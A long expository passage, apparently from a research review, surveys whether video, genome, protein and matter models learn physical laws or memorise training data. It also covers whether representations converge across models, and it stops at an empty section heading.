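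*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates whether a model has learned the law from whether it has the starting state. The researchers adapted six video models, already trained on large collections of video, to predict how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Each model received the ceiling's motion and a first frame, and generated 12 seconds of video, two seconds at a time. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained small additions to them on 5,206 simulated videos, using a loss that compared generated and simulated videos and contained no physics term. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

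The lamp's angle θ follows a known equation:

θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

Here u is the position of the ceiling, L the effective length of the lamp, ω its natural frequency and ζ the damping, and each prime stands for one rate of change. Li and colleagues tested three consequences. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling moves at the lamp's own frequency (resonance). It should move on an arc, rising at both ends of its swing. And large swings should take longer than small ones, because gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to sin θ, which is smaller than θ. For a swing of size θ₀, in radians, the period is:

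T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16)

The exact period grows by 7.1% as the swing increases from 10° to 60°. This third effect, called softening, accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement in the training videos.

| Model | Average error in horizontal position | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after 2 seconds of real swinging | Softening, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In 3 of 4 runs |
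| HunyuanVideo 1.5, Helios, Cosmos 3 Nano, Kandinsky | 22.3–25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

Ignoring the softening would barely have raised a squared-error loss, but five models learned it. The difference between the last two columns is also informative. When Li and colleagues gave HunyuanVideo a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, the lamp stayed there, as if there were no gravity. When they gave it two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung, and its period lengthened as it should. The model failed in the first case because it could not infer the lamp's state from one frame, though a viewer of that video would conclude that it knew nothing about pendulums. Some failures on Physics-IQ may have the same cause.

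The models also generalised beyond the lamps in their adaptation videos, whose effective lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the swings in Wan's videos matched lengths within about 6% of the correct ones, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away. This looks different from the case-based behaviour that Kang and colleagues found. Wan also inferred the length from the image. When Li and colleagues supplied a wrong number for the length, the timing in Wan's videos still fitted the lamp in the image, whereas the equation of motion gave very inaccurate results with the same wrong number.

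Wan's earlier training on large amounts of ordinary video probably made the difference. Li and colleagues trained two networks on the same simulated lamps without that earlier training. Both predicted the familiar kind of scene with about half of Wan's error, and both showed softening after two seconds of real swinging. But they distorted the lamp when starting from a single frame at 45° or 60°, and they merged three lamps in a scene into one. They got the timing of the shorter and longer lamps right in fewer than half of the tests that Wan always got right.

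This is the best evidence so far that video training can produce a network that behaves as if a law held, but it is unclear how far this extends. The adaptation videos rarely showed swings beyond 45° but did include some, so the softening test was not entirely outside their range. Nobody knows how many swinging lamps were in the models' original training data, so a lamp outside the simulated range may still resemble ones in that data. A pendulum also moves smoothly, without impacts. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block lost only 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have.

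An accuracy score can also mislead. Giving the model the true preceding frames reduced its position error on the rocking block, but it still got the impact wrong. Removing some of the added parameters made its error on the lamp 4.5 times larger, but it still passed the tests of resonance, arc and softening.

### Measuring current models

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as their developers had released them, whereas Li and colleagues had adapted their models to the test. It used 40 small experiments in mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, magnetism and other areas. For each experiment, a model received a generated picture of the setup and a text describing how the experiment should proceed, and produced four videos. Software then measured angles, periods and liquid levels in the videos.

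Gao and colleagues chose relationships that do not depend on the scale or speed of the video. For example, the distance an object falls from rest grows with the square of the time, even in slow motion. Another AI model first checked that the objects stayed visible and consistent. This check counted for 15% of the score and the physics for 85%, and videos that failed the check got no credit for physics.

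| Model | All 40 experiments | Free fall | Reflected light | Connected vessels | Melting ice with a stone inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 30 | 96 | 97 | 15 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 26 | 50 | 98 | 0 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 35 | 0 | 98 | 4 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 24 | 96 | 99 | 0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.7 | 23 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 34 | 3 | 97 | 9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 32.0 | 24 | 25 | 95 | 0 |
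| CogVideoX 1.5 | 18.8 | 18 | 0 | 94 | 0 |

Every model did well on connected vessels, where the water must stand equally high in each. This is weak evidence of physics, since a video in which little happens can meet that condition. Free fall is a better test. The models made objects fall, but judging by their scores, at the wrong rate. All the free-fall videos passed the consistency check, yet their average score was only 26.6. Up to 15 of those points came from the check itself, so the average for the physics alone was between 14 and 17 out of 100.

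The scoring is strict. In one experiment, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. If it takes 1.8 times as long, which few viewers would notice, it scores about 51 out of 100 on that measurement. A total of 57.8 therefore does not mean that 42% of the physics looked wrong. The measuring software seems sound, since simulated videos that obeyed the laws scored 97.5 on average. The software ranked pairs of videos the same way as a human judge 52% of the time, but two human judges agreed with each other only 57% of the time. This low agreement between people is a reason to measure the physics in videos instead of asking people whether it looks right.

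Text prompts make it harder to test whether a video model has learned physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model captures the dynamics or because the prompt mentions falling. Gao and colleagues' prompts describe how each experiment unfolds, so the fact that an object starts to fall is weak evidence that the model has learned the dynamics. The rate of the fall is better evidence because the prompt does not give it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes current video models as capturing regularities that accompany physical behaviour without enforcing the laws, and treats it as an open question whether learning from video can ever be enough.

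Li and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both studied Wan 2.2. After training on a few thousand simulated videos of lamps, the model reproduced a subtle property of pendulums. As released, it scored 23 on free fall, one of the simplest physical laws. Ordinary video had apparently made the pendulum's law easy for it to learn, but had not taught it to apply even a simpler law consistently by default.

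### Rewarding obedience to Newton's laws

Some researchers now train the law in directly. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, fine-tuned the open video model OpenSora on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly or slide on a ramp. They then trained it further with a reward they call NewtonRewards. Under constant forces, an object's velocity v changes by the same amount in every frame, so:

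v(t + 1) − 2v(t) + v(t − 1) = 0

Under constant acceleration, an object's velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. Velocities of 2, 4 and 6 pixels per frame fit this pattern, while in 2, 4 and 5 the last velocity is off by 1. A separate network estimates the velocities from the generated video, and training adjusts the video model's parameters to reduce these errors.

An object that disappears satisfies the equation perfectly, because its velocity is zero from then on. When Le and colleagues used this reward alone, objects did vanish. To prevent this, they added a second term that uses Meta's V-JEPA 2 to keep the generated video's features close to those of a simulated reference video. The version without this term had the smallest acceleration error of all those they compared, 24% below the starting model, so a model can score well on the law while its videos get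 worse.

With both terms, velocity error fell by 6% and acceleration error by 8%. In scenes outside the training range, with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps, they fell by 10% and 16%. These gains are modest. After the reward, velocity error in the unfamiliar scenes was 0.38, still well above the starting model's 0.28 in familiar ones, so the reward narrowed but did not close the gap that Kang and colleagues had described.

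This kind of success does not count as learning physics from video alone, because people wrote the equation in the reward and used equations to produce the 50,000 clips and the reference videos. The same is true to a lesser degree of Li and colleagues' lamps. They left physics out of the loss, but they computed every adaptation video from the pendulum equation. Vafa, Liu, Kang and their colleagues also trained on simulations. Of the video studies, only the tests by Motamed, Gao and their colleagues come close to measuring what models learn from ordinary footage. The models mostly failed those tests, and most of them also take text.

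People can check the equation for constant acceleration against measurements, as they can the equations behind ERA5, but it is wrong for a pendulum, for a feather in air and at the moment a ball bounces. A model that learned to satisfy it everywhere would get those cases wrong. A reward like this also requires someone to know the law in advance, so it cannot help a model find one that nobody has written down.

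## What models of genomes and proteins learn

Researchers can check the motion of a generated orbit or pendulum against a known equation, but no such equation exists for a gene. A model of genomes or proteins can predict its data well by learning some of the chemistry that makes a sequence work, or by learning which known sequences a new one resembles.

### What a biological sequence records

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Many genes are stretches of DNA that specify a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Biologists also write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter. The protein chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

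Cells occasionally make errors when they copy DNA. An error that stops an essential protein from folding usually kills the organism or leaves it with fewer offspring, so later generations rarely carry it. Because of this natural selection, the sequences that survive partly reflect the physics of protein folding. Many other changes barely affect survival, and chance largely determines whether they spread or die out.

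Sequences can also be similar because of shared ancestry. Many human proteins are nearly identical to a chimpanzee's, partly because the two species split only six or seven million years ago and most letters have not changed since. Two species may therefore share a letter because no other letter works in that position, or only because both inherited it.

### Predicting a hidden letter

Biologists compare related proteins by writing them one below the other so that corresponding positions line up, which they call an alignment. Here is an invented one, with six positions from the same protein in eight animals:

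| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | G | K | A | E | H | L |
| Mouse | G | K | S | E | H | L |
| Chicken | G | K | T | E | H | V |
| Frog | G | K | V | E | H | V |
| Trout | G | K | A | E | H | L |
| Fly | G | E | A | K | H | I |
| Beetle | G | E | S | K | H | L |
| Wasp | G | E | T | K | H | I |

Someone who knew nothing about proteins but had to guess a hidden letter would learn to bet heavily on H at position 5 and to spread their bets at position 3. The bets show which positions tolerate change. Researchers turn them into a score for a mutation:

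score = log₂ [ p(new letter) / p(original letter) ]

One can add 1 to the count of each of the 20 amino acids, so that p is (count + 1)/28 and missing amino acids don't get a probability of zero. In the human protein, changing A to S at position 3 then scores −0.42, and changing L to V at position 6 scores −0.74. Changing H to S at position 5 scores −3.17, so it is probably harmful.

Positions 2 and 4 change together. K has a positive charge and E a negative one, and every animal has one of each, which suggests that the two amino acids attract each other in the folded protein. A predictor that uses position 4 to predict position 2 is right every time in this alignment, so it has learned something about the protein's shape without any data on shapes.

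But the three insects may have inherited the swapped pair from a single ancestor, in which case the table contains one piece of evidence for the swap instead of three. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) describes this problem. Its statistical model assumes that sequences are independent, but species share ancestors, and biologists sequence many strains of some species and none of others. Both create correlations that have nothing to do with function.

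The usual remedy is to give less weight to sequences with many near-duplicates. If 90 strains of one bacterium have L at some position and 10 distant species have V, the raw frequency of L is 90%. Counting the 90 strains as one sequence reduces it to 1 in 11, or 9%.

### Evo 2, ESM and AlphaFold 3

Language models apply the same guessing to all families of sequences at once. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter of DNA from the letters before it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model trained on 9 trillion letters, about 2,900 times the length of the human genome, and can process a million letters at a time. It has up to 40 billion parameters, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Its code repository now also offers a 20-billion-parameter version that the developers describe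 as equally good and twice as fast.

Without any training on medical labels, Evo 2 predicts which variants of BRCA1 are harmful, including some that greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. It also predicts which mutations in noncoding DNA cause disease. These predictions are useful, but they don't require knowledge of chemistry, because mutations are more likely to be harmful at positions that have stayed the same in most mammals.

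*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a commentary from April 2025, points out that many tests of the sequences Evo 2 generates resemble tests of recall, because they reward output that is close to the training genomes. At that time, nobody had built one of the generated genomes and tested it in a living cell. The 2026 paper on Evo 2 includes laboratory tests of designed DNA whose accessibility to the cell's machinery matched the design, though other predictive models guided the search for those sequences.

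The ESM protein language models predict hidden amino acids from the ones on both sides, as *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes for ESM2. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released the newest generation in May. Its language model, ESMC, learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences and has up to 6 billion parameters. Biohub argues that evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so the patterns in these sequences implicitly encode the physical rules behind them.

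AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the positions of atoms in proteins and the molecules that attach to them, such as drugs. A small molecule that attaches to a protein is called a ligand, the place where it attaches is its binding site or pocket, and a model that predicts both structures at once is a co-folding model. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the two stages that most such models share. A large network takes the sequence and an alignment of related sequences and builds a list of numbers for every pair of units. A smaller network then uses these numbers to generate the position of every atom.

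Researchers compare a predicted ligand with the measured one by the typical distance between corresponding atoms, the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √[ (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted and measured positions of atom i. A prediction normally counts as correct below 2 Å, a little more than one carbon–carbon bond length. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 was correct for 80.5% of ligands on a standard test called PoseBusters, and for 93.2% when given the pocket's location. Physics-based docking programs such as AutoDock Vina reach about 60% when given the pocket.

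Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that Google DeepMind has dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Some of its members went to Isomorphic Labs, which announced a successor to AlphaFold 3, called IsoDDE, in February 2026. Biohub's ESMFold2, which builds structures from ESMC's output, matches or beats AlphaFold 3 on several tests.

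### Species bias

A protein language model's score for a protein depends partly on how often biologists have sequenced the species it came from, and not only on what makes the protein work. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, found that proteins from some species got systematically higher probabilities than the corresponding proteins from others, whatever the protein. Unequal sampling of species in the databases explained much of the difference.

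The bias matters because designers use these probabilities to choose among variants. Someone who starts with an enzyme from a heat-loving microbe and keeps every change that raises its probability may make it more like the enzymes of common laboratory species, which fall apart at high temperatures. Ding and Steinhardt found that the bias can hurt attempts to make proteins more heat-resistant.

*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) identified one dominant direction in the internal representations of the ESM models. It runs from ordinary cellular proteins through viral ones to shuffled and random sequences, and it tracks how well the model predicts each sequence. Viral proteins work well in nature, so their place next to scrambled sequences reflects how rarely they appear in the training data. Larger models narrowed the gap between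 viral and cellular proteins, but by different amounts for different families of viruses.

Ancestry can also make a model look better than it is. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* (Tule, Foley and Bodén, 2025) showed that these models largely recover the family trees of proteins without being trained to do so. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) explains how this distorts tests of how well models predict whether two proteins interact. The known interacting pairs almost always come from a single species. Researchers usually create the non-interacting examples by pairing proteins at random from a mixture of species, so those almost always come from two. A program that answered "yes" whenever both proteins came from the same species would score very well, but it would be useless for its real purpose of finding which of the thousands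 of proteins in one cell interact.

### Evolution and human writing as filtered samples

Genome archives, like text archives, are filtered records that contain many copies. People write down what they find worth telling, and others copy some of it. Organisms that leave descendants pass on their variants, and biologists sequence some of those. A thousand bacterial strains that inherited the same DNA letter from one ancestor do not provide a thousand independent observations, just as a thousand websites repeating one myth do not. A model trained on either archive still learns its frequencies with the copies included.

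A false sentence can spread because people like it, whereas a protein sequence survives only if the protein works well enough in a real cell. A letter in the sequence that is the same in distantly related species is therefore better evidence about chemistry than a widely repeated belief is about the world. But selection tests a protein only under the conditions in which the organism lives, so it has never tested human enzymes at 80 °C or with a newly invented drug.

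Archives of genetic sequences and protein structures contain few failures. Few of the sequences come from organisms that died young because of a mutation, and few of the structure records show a molecule that failed to bind.

### Binding sites that should not bind

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces between atoms. The study gave AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 a protein with its binding site destroyed. A model using those forces should have placed the ligand elsewhere.

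The main test used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold it in place. The researchers made three altered versions of the protein, each replacing all 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

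To check their expectations, they also simulated the forces between the atoms of each altered pair and measured how often ATP stayed bound:

| Pocket of CDK2 | Time bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All place ATP roughly correctly, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| All glycine | 42% | All keep ATP in the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | All favour the old pocket, and two keep ATP entirely inside it |
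| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All keep ATP in the old pocket |

Several predictions for the altered pockets had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence than the other two because ATP still bound much of the time in the simulation. The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the ligand partway out. When they blocked the hydrogen bonds of a glucose molecule one by one, Chai-1 removed it from its pocket after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

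The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. But three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor that none of them had trained on. Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 complexes in a standard collection and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly stayed where they were. Among the predictions with high confidence scores, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the pocket was destroyed, so the confidence score was a poor warning of this error.

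Masters and colleagues attribute the failure to the inputs. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so a version with 11 changes is still 96% identical to the original. A search for its relatives will very likely return the same sequences as before, all with a working pocket. The alignment then still indicates the usual pocket, and the 11 changed amino acids have little influence compared with hundreds of relatives.

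The training structures show molecules that did bind, so a co-folding model learns where a ligand sits given that it binds somewhere. For a pocket packed with phenylalanine, there may be no correct position to predict. This may make it reasonable for the models to keep ATP on the protein, but not to put it where other atoms already are.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Runs N' Poses, a test by Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, measures the same weakness on natural proteins. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the models tested. Each structure gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its pocket and the ligand's position in it resemble anything in the training data. The version of *Runs N' Poses* hosted by Polaris has 477 structures above 80 and only 76 below 20. New structures are thus mostly similar to old ones,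 so a model's average accuracy over all of them is a poor measure of how well it predicts unfamiliar ones.

The study *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* concludes that the models "largely memorise ligand poses from their training data". Accuracy fell as similarity to the training data fell. The problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket during training, and somewhat milder for molecules such as cofactors, which bind to many different proteins. Similarly, the video models that trained on many combinations of objects handled new combinations better.

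Independent success rates for 2026 models are still low. On a subset of the least familiar pairs, Jang and colleagues measured success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2 and 21.1% for Protenix, an open model from ByteDance. AlphaFold 3 scored 74.4% on Runs N' Poses as a whole in a test by the developers of a rival model, who defined success differently. The percentages on the subset are consistent with a set of 90 ligands, so AlphaFold 3's lead over ESMFold2 would be one ligand.

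Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of several models. This raised ESMFold2's success rate on one type of antibody test from 52% to 63%, but on the unfamiliar ligands it only brought the score level with AlphaFold 3's. The models were trained on largely the same archive, so they probably lack the same examples.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the pairs scoring below 20, and acknowledges that AlphaFold 3 is weak there. If this holds up, much of the failure on these pairs was due to AlphaFold 3 itself, not to the pairs being inherently hard to predict. But outsiders cannot run IsoDDE, and Clinical Laboratory International notes that the company's report gives few details of the model's design or training. There are also only about 76 cases, so a success rate near 30% has a margin of error of roughly ten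 percentage points.

The date cutoff does not fully separate old structures from new ones either. *BioEmu2* (2026), which describes another structure model, removed 584 structures from the test because scientists had submitted them to the archive before the cutoff and the archive released them only after it.

### Larger models and mutation effects

Larger protein language models are not always better at predicting how well a protein works. Researchers test this with ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory experiments in which scientists made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. They rank the variants by the model's score and compare that ranking with the measured one, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the ESM2 family, the correlation rose up to the version with 650 million parameters, then fell slightly at 3 billion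 and again at 15 billion. This suggests that getting better at predicting a protein's letters may not mean getting better at predicting its function.

A better predictor can judge mutations less well, as the invented alignment shows. With the simple counts, the human protein's A at position 3 had a probability of 4/28 and a loss of 2.8 bits. A larger model might infer from the rest of the sequence that the protein is human, and give A a probability of 0.99 and S a probability of 0.002. Its loss would fall to 0.01 bits, but its score for changing A to S would drop from −0.42 to about −9, although mice and beetles do well with S. The model's better knowledge of ancestry would hide how much the position tolerates change.

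*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* reports a similar effect within a single sequence, where repeated stretches distort the scores. A model can predict a letter in one repeat by copying it from the other, so any change to that letter looks unlikely, whether or not it does harm.

More data of the same kind does not reliably help either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 models with the same design, each trained on the protein sequences known as of a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation between the models' predictions and the results of 213 ProteinGym experiments rose and fell across the years, peaking at 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021, while the database gained about a billion sequences, many of them similar to existing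 entries. Predictions tended to improve with later data for proteins with many known relatives, but were weak or got worse for proteins with few.

β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, was an exception. The correlation for it rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation. Their results do rule out a smooth plateau, but fluctuating scores are not evidence that another billion sequences would help.

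Larger models still do better on other tasks. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMC gets better with scale at identifying which amino acids touch in the folded protein, and *SeedFold* (2025) found that widening the network improves structure predictors. This fits the way alignments reveal contacts, through letters that change together. Recognising the family does not spoil that signal the way it spoils the score of a single mutation.

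### Better data, known structures and physics

Developers can reduce the influence of ancestry by adding sequences from DNA found in soil or seawater, which comes from organisms nobody has grown in a laboratory, or by giving common families less weight, as *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* describes. Laboratory measurements help more per example. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple formula to a model's representations using 10% of each experiment's measurements, the average correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated because a random split puts different mutations at the same position into both the training and test sets.

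Adding structure also helps. In the ProteinGym rankings, several much smaller models that also receive a protein's structure or an alignment of its relatives do better than the largest ESM2. Experimental structures are scarce, so developers often train on predicted ones. According to Biohub's *ESMFold2* documentation, the model learned from the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold's database of predictions. It may therefore have learned some of AlphaFold's errors, just as a weather model trained on a reanalysis may learn errors from the model that filled gaps in the observations.

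Laboratory tests provide the strongest evidence that sequence models learn transferable chemistry. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that should attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. By Biohub's own account, between 36% and 88% of the compact designs attached in experiments, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so copying a known sequence cannot explain the results. But all five targets are well studied, so their structures were probably in the training data, and a new sequence can still attach in a known way.

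Physics can correct a model's prediction afterward. Energy minimization calculates the forces between the atoms and repeatedly moves each atom slightly in the direction of the force on it, until the forces nearly vanish. This removes overlaps and stretched bonds. Newer models need this correction less. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its co-folding model had a success rate of 85.9% on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, and 85.2% when predictions also had to be physically possible.

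A physically possible prediction can still be wrong. Energy minimization only makes small adjustments, so it would leave ATP in a pocket where it does not belong. Masters and colleagues therefore recommend following important predictions with simulations like theirs, in which the ligand is free to leave. These simulations need far more computation than a prediction, and their force formulas are approximations fitted to measurements and quantum calculations.

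## Whether models trained on different data form the same concepts

AlphaFold 3 still tended to place ATP in a protein's usual binding pocket after researchers had blocked it, whereas a chemist distinguishes a blocked pocket from an open one. People can predict a model's behaviour more easily if it uses concepts like theirs. If a network trained on measurements formed roughly human concepts anyway, leaving out human writing would not make its behaviour much harder to predict.

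### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same objects.

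Huh and colleagues expect three pressures to cause this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which a network learns to make the similarity of two observations depend on how much more often they occur together than by chance:

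similarity(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of all minutes, and both occur in 0.8%. They occur together 80 times as often as they would if they were independent, so their similarity is log₂ 80, or about 6.3. If one instrument records every event as an image and another as a word, the probabilities are the same in both records. Networks trained on the two records would therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant.

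The proof fails if either record leaves something out, as real records do. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and Huh and colleagues accept that a photograph cannot easily express a belief in free speech. They also limit the hypothesis to models that do many tasks well, since a specialised model may succeed with shortcuts. Most models of weather or proteins are specialised. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

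### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by checking whether two models place the same items close together:

1. Collect n items that both models can process in some form, such as photographs with captions.
2. Run the photographs through an image model and the captions through a language model, and save the list of numbers each model computes for each item.
3. For each item, find the k items with the most similar lists in the image model, and do the same in the language model.
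4. Count the items that appear in both sets and divide by k.
5. Average the result over all n items.

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the sets of item i's nearest neighbours in the two models. If the image model's two nearest neighbours for a husky are a wolf and a snowfield, and the language model's are a wolf and a poodle, the husky scores 1/2. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average.

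With 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Scores rose as the language models got better at predicting text, and reached 0.16, which means the most similar models shared about 1.6 of every 10 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures to choose neighbours from. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models of the same type kept agreeing. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was always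 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model thus agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within them.

### Similarity caused by size or design

Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. A common one is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that CKA rises with the size of the models even if they have nothing in common. For two tables of independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly r/(1 + r), where r is the number of values per item divided by the number of items. That gives 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.89 for r = 8, the highest ratio in their data.

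Deeper models also have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole search for the best match. Doing this many times shows what luck alone produces. They take the score that luck exceeds only 5% of the time, τ, and rescale:

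corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 into 0.20 when τ = 0.25. Over 204 pairs of image and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Most of the support from CKA had therefore come from model size.

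Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that limit. The study linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, and found that more capable models agreed more on those links, including links between distant groups. Agreement was weaker when the distances also had to match. Koepke and colleagues instead argue that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are already a coarse group, so what Gröger and colleagues call local similarity is only agreement on broad categories.

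Even untrained networks can look similar to each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design, and a comparison without an untrained baseline can't show what the data contributed.

### Molecules, materials and galaxies

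Models of matter are a better test for physical data, because most of them never process human writing. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Many were interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions. Potentials with lower energy error had representations more similar to those of the best model. Models that received molecules as strings of letters also had representations similar to those of models that received three-dimensional positions.

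Edamadaka and colleagues see this as evidence for a common representation of physical reality. But the potentials learned from calculated energies, and nearly all of those calculations used versions of the same quantum-mechanical approximation, so the models may be converging on that approximation rather than on physical reality. On familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models that had the same design but were trained on different data.

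The result was different for large molecules unlike the models' training materials. Nearly all the models predicted badly, but their representations contained almost the same limited information, and models with the same design were the most alike. Similar representations can therefore mean that models are missing the same information. Anyone who treated agreement between several potentials as a sign of reliability would be misled on unfamiliar structures, where a warning matters most.

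Models can also agree because they share inputs. The interatomic potentials receive the atomic number of every atom, so two of them may place iron near cobalt only because both received these numbers. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting each element's average from the representation of its atoms before comparing two models. For proteins, Edamadaka and colleagues found that sequence models and structure models were nearly twice as similar to each other as the best such pairs for small molecules. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a review, points out that some of this similarity may come from shared ancestry, since related proteins have both similar sequences and similar structures. A comparison with a simple ranking by sequence similarity would show how much comes from ancestry.

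*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared neighbourhoods have any practical use in astronomy. The researchers ran 36 models on observations of the same objects from different telescopes, and all 139 comparisons showed more shared neighbours than chance. They then fitted a formula that estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance, from a model's representation of images from one telescope. They applied this formula to the same model's representation of images from another telescope.

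Within one telescope's data, the formula had an average R² of 0.50. When it was applied to a different telescope's data, R² was negative in every case, with a median of −1.43, which is worse than guessing the average redshift each time. This can happen even when two models give each object similar neighbours. A mirror image of a map keeps every town's neighbours but reverses east and west, so directions written for one map lead the wrong way on the other. The test was strict because Duraphe and colleagues did not allow any adjustment between telescopes, and a small one might have repaired the formula. But the result shows that a category located in one model cannot simply be read out of another that arranges the items similarly.

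### Features inside genome and protein models

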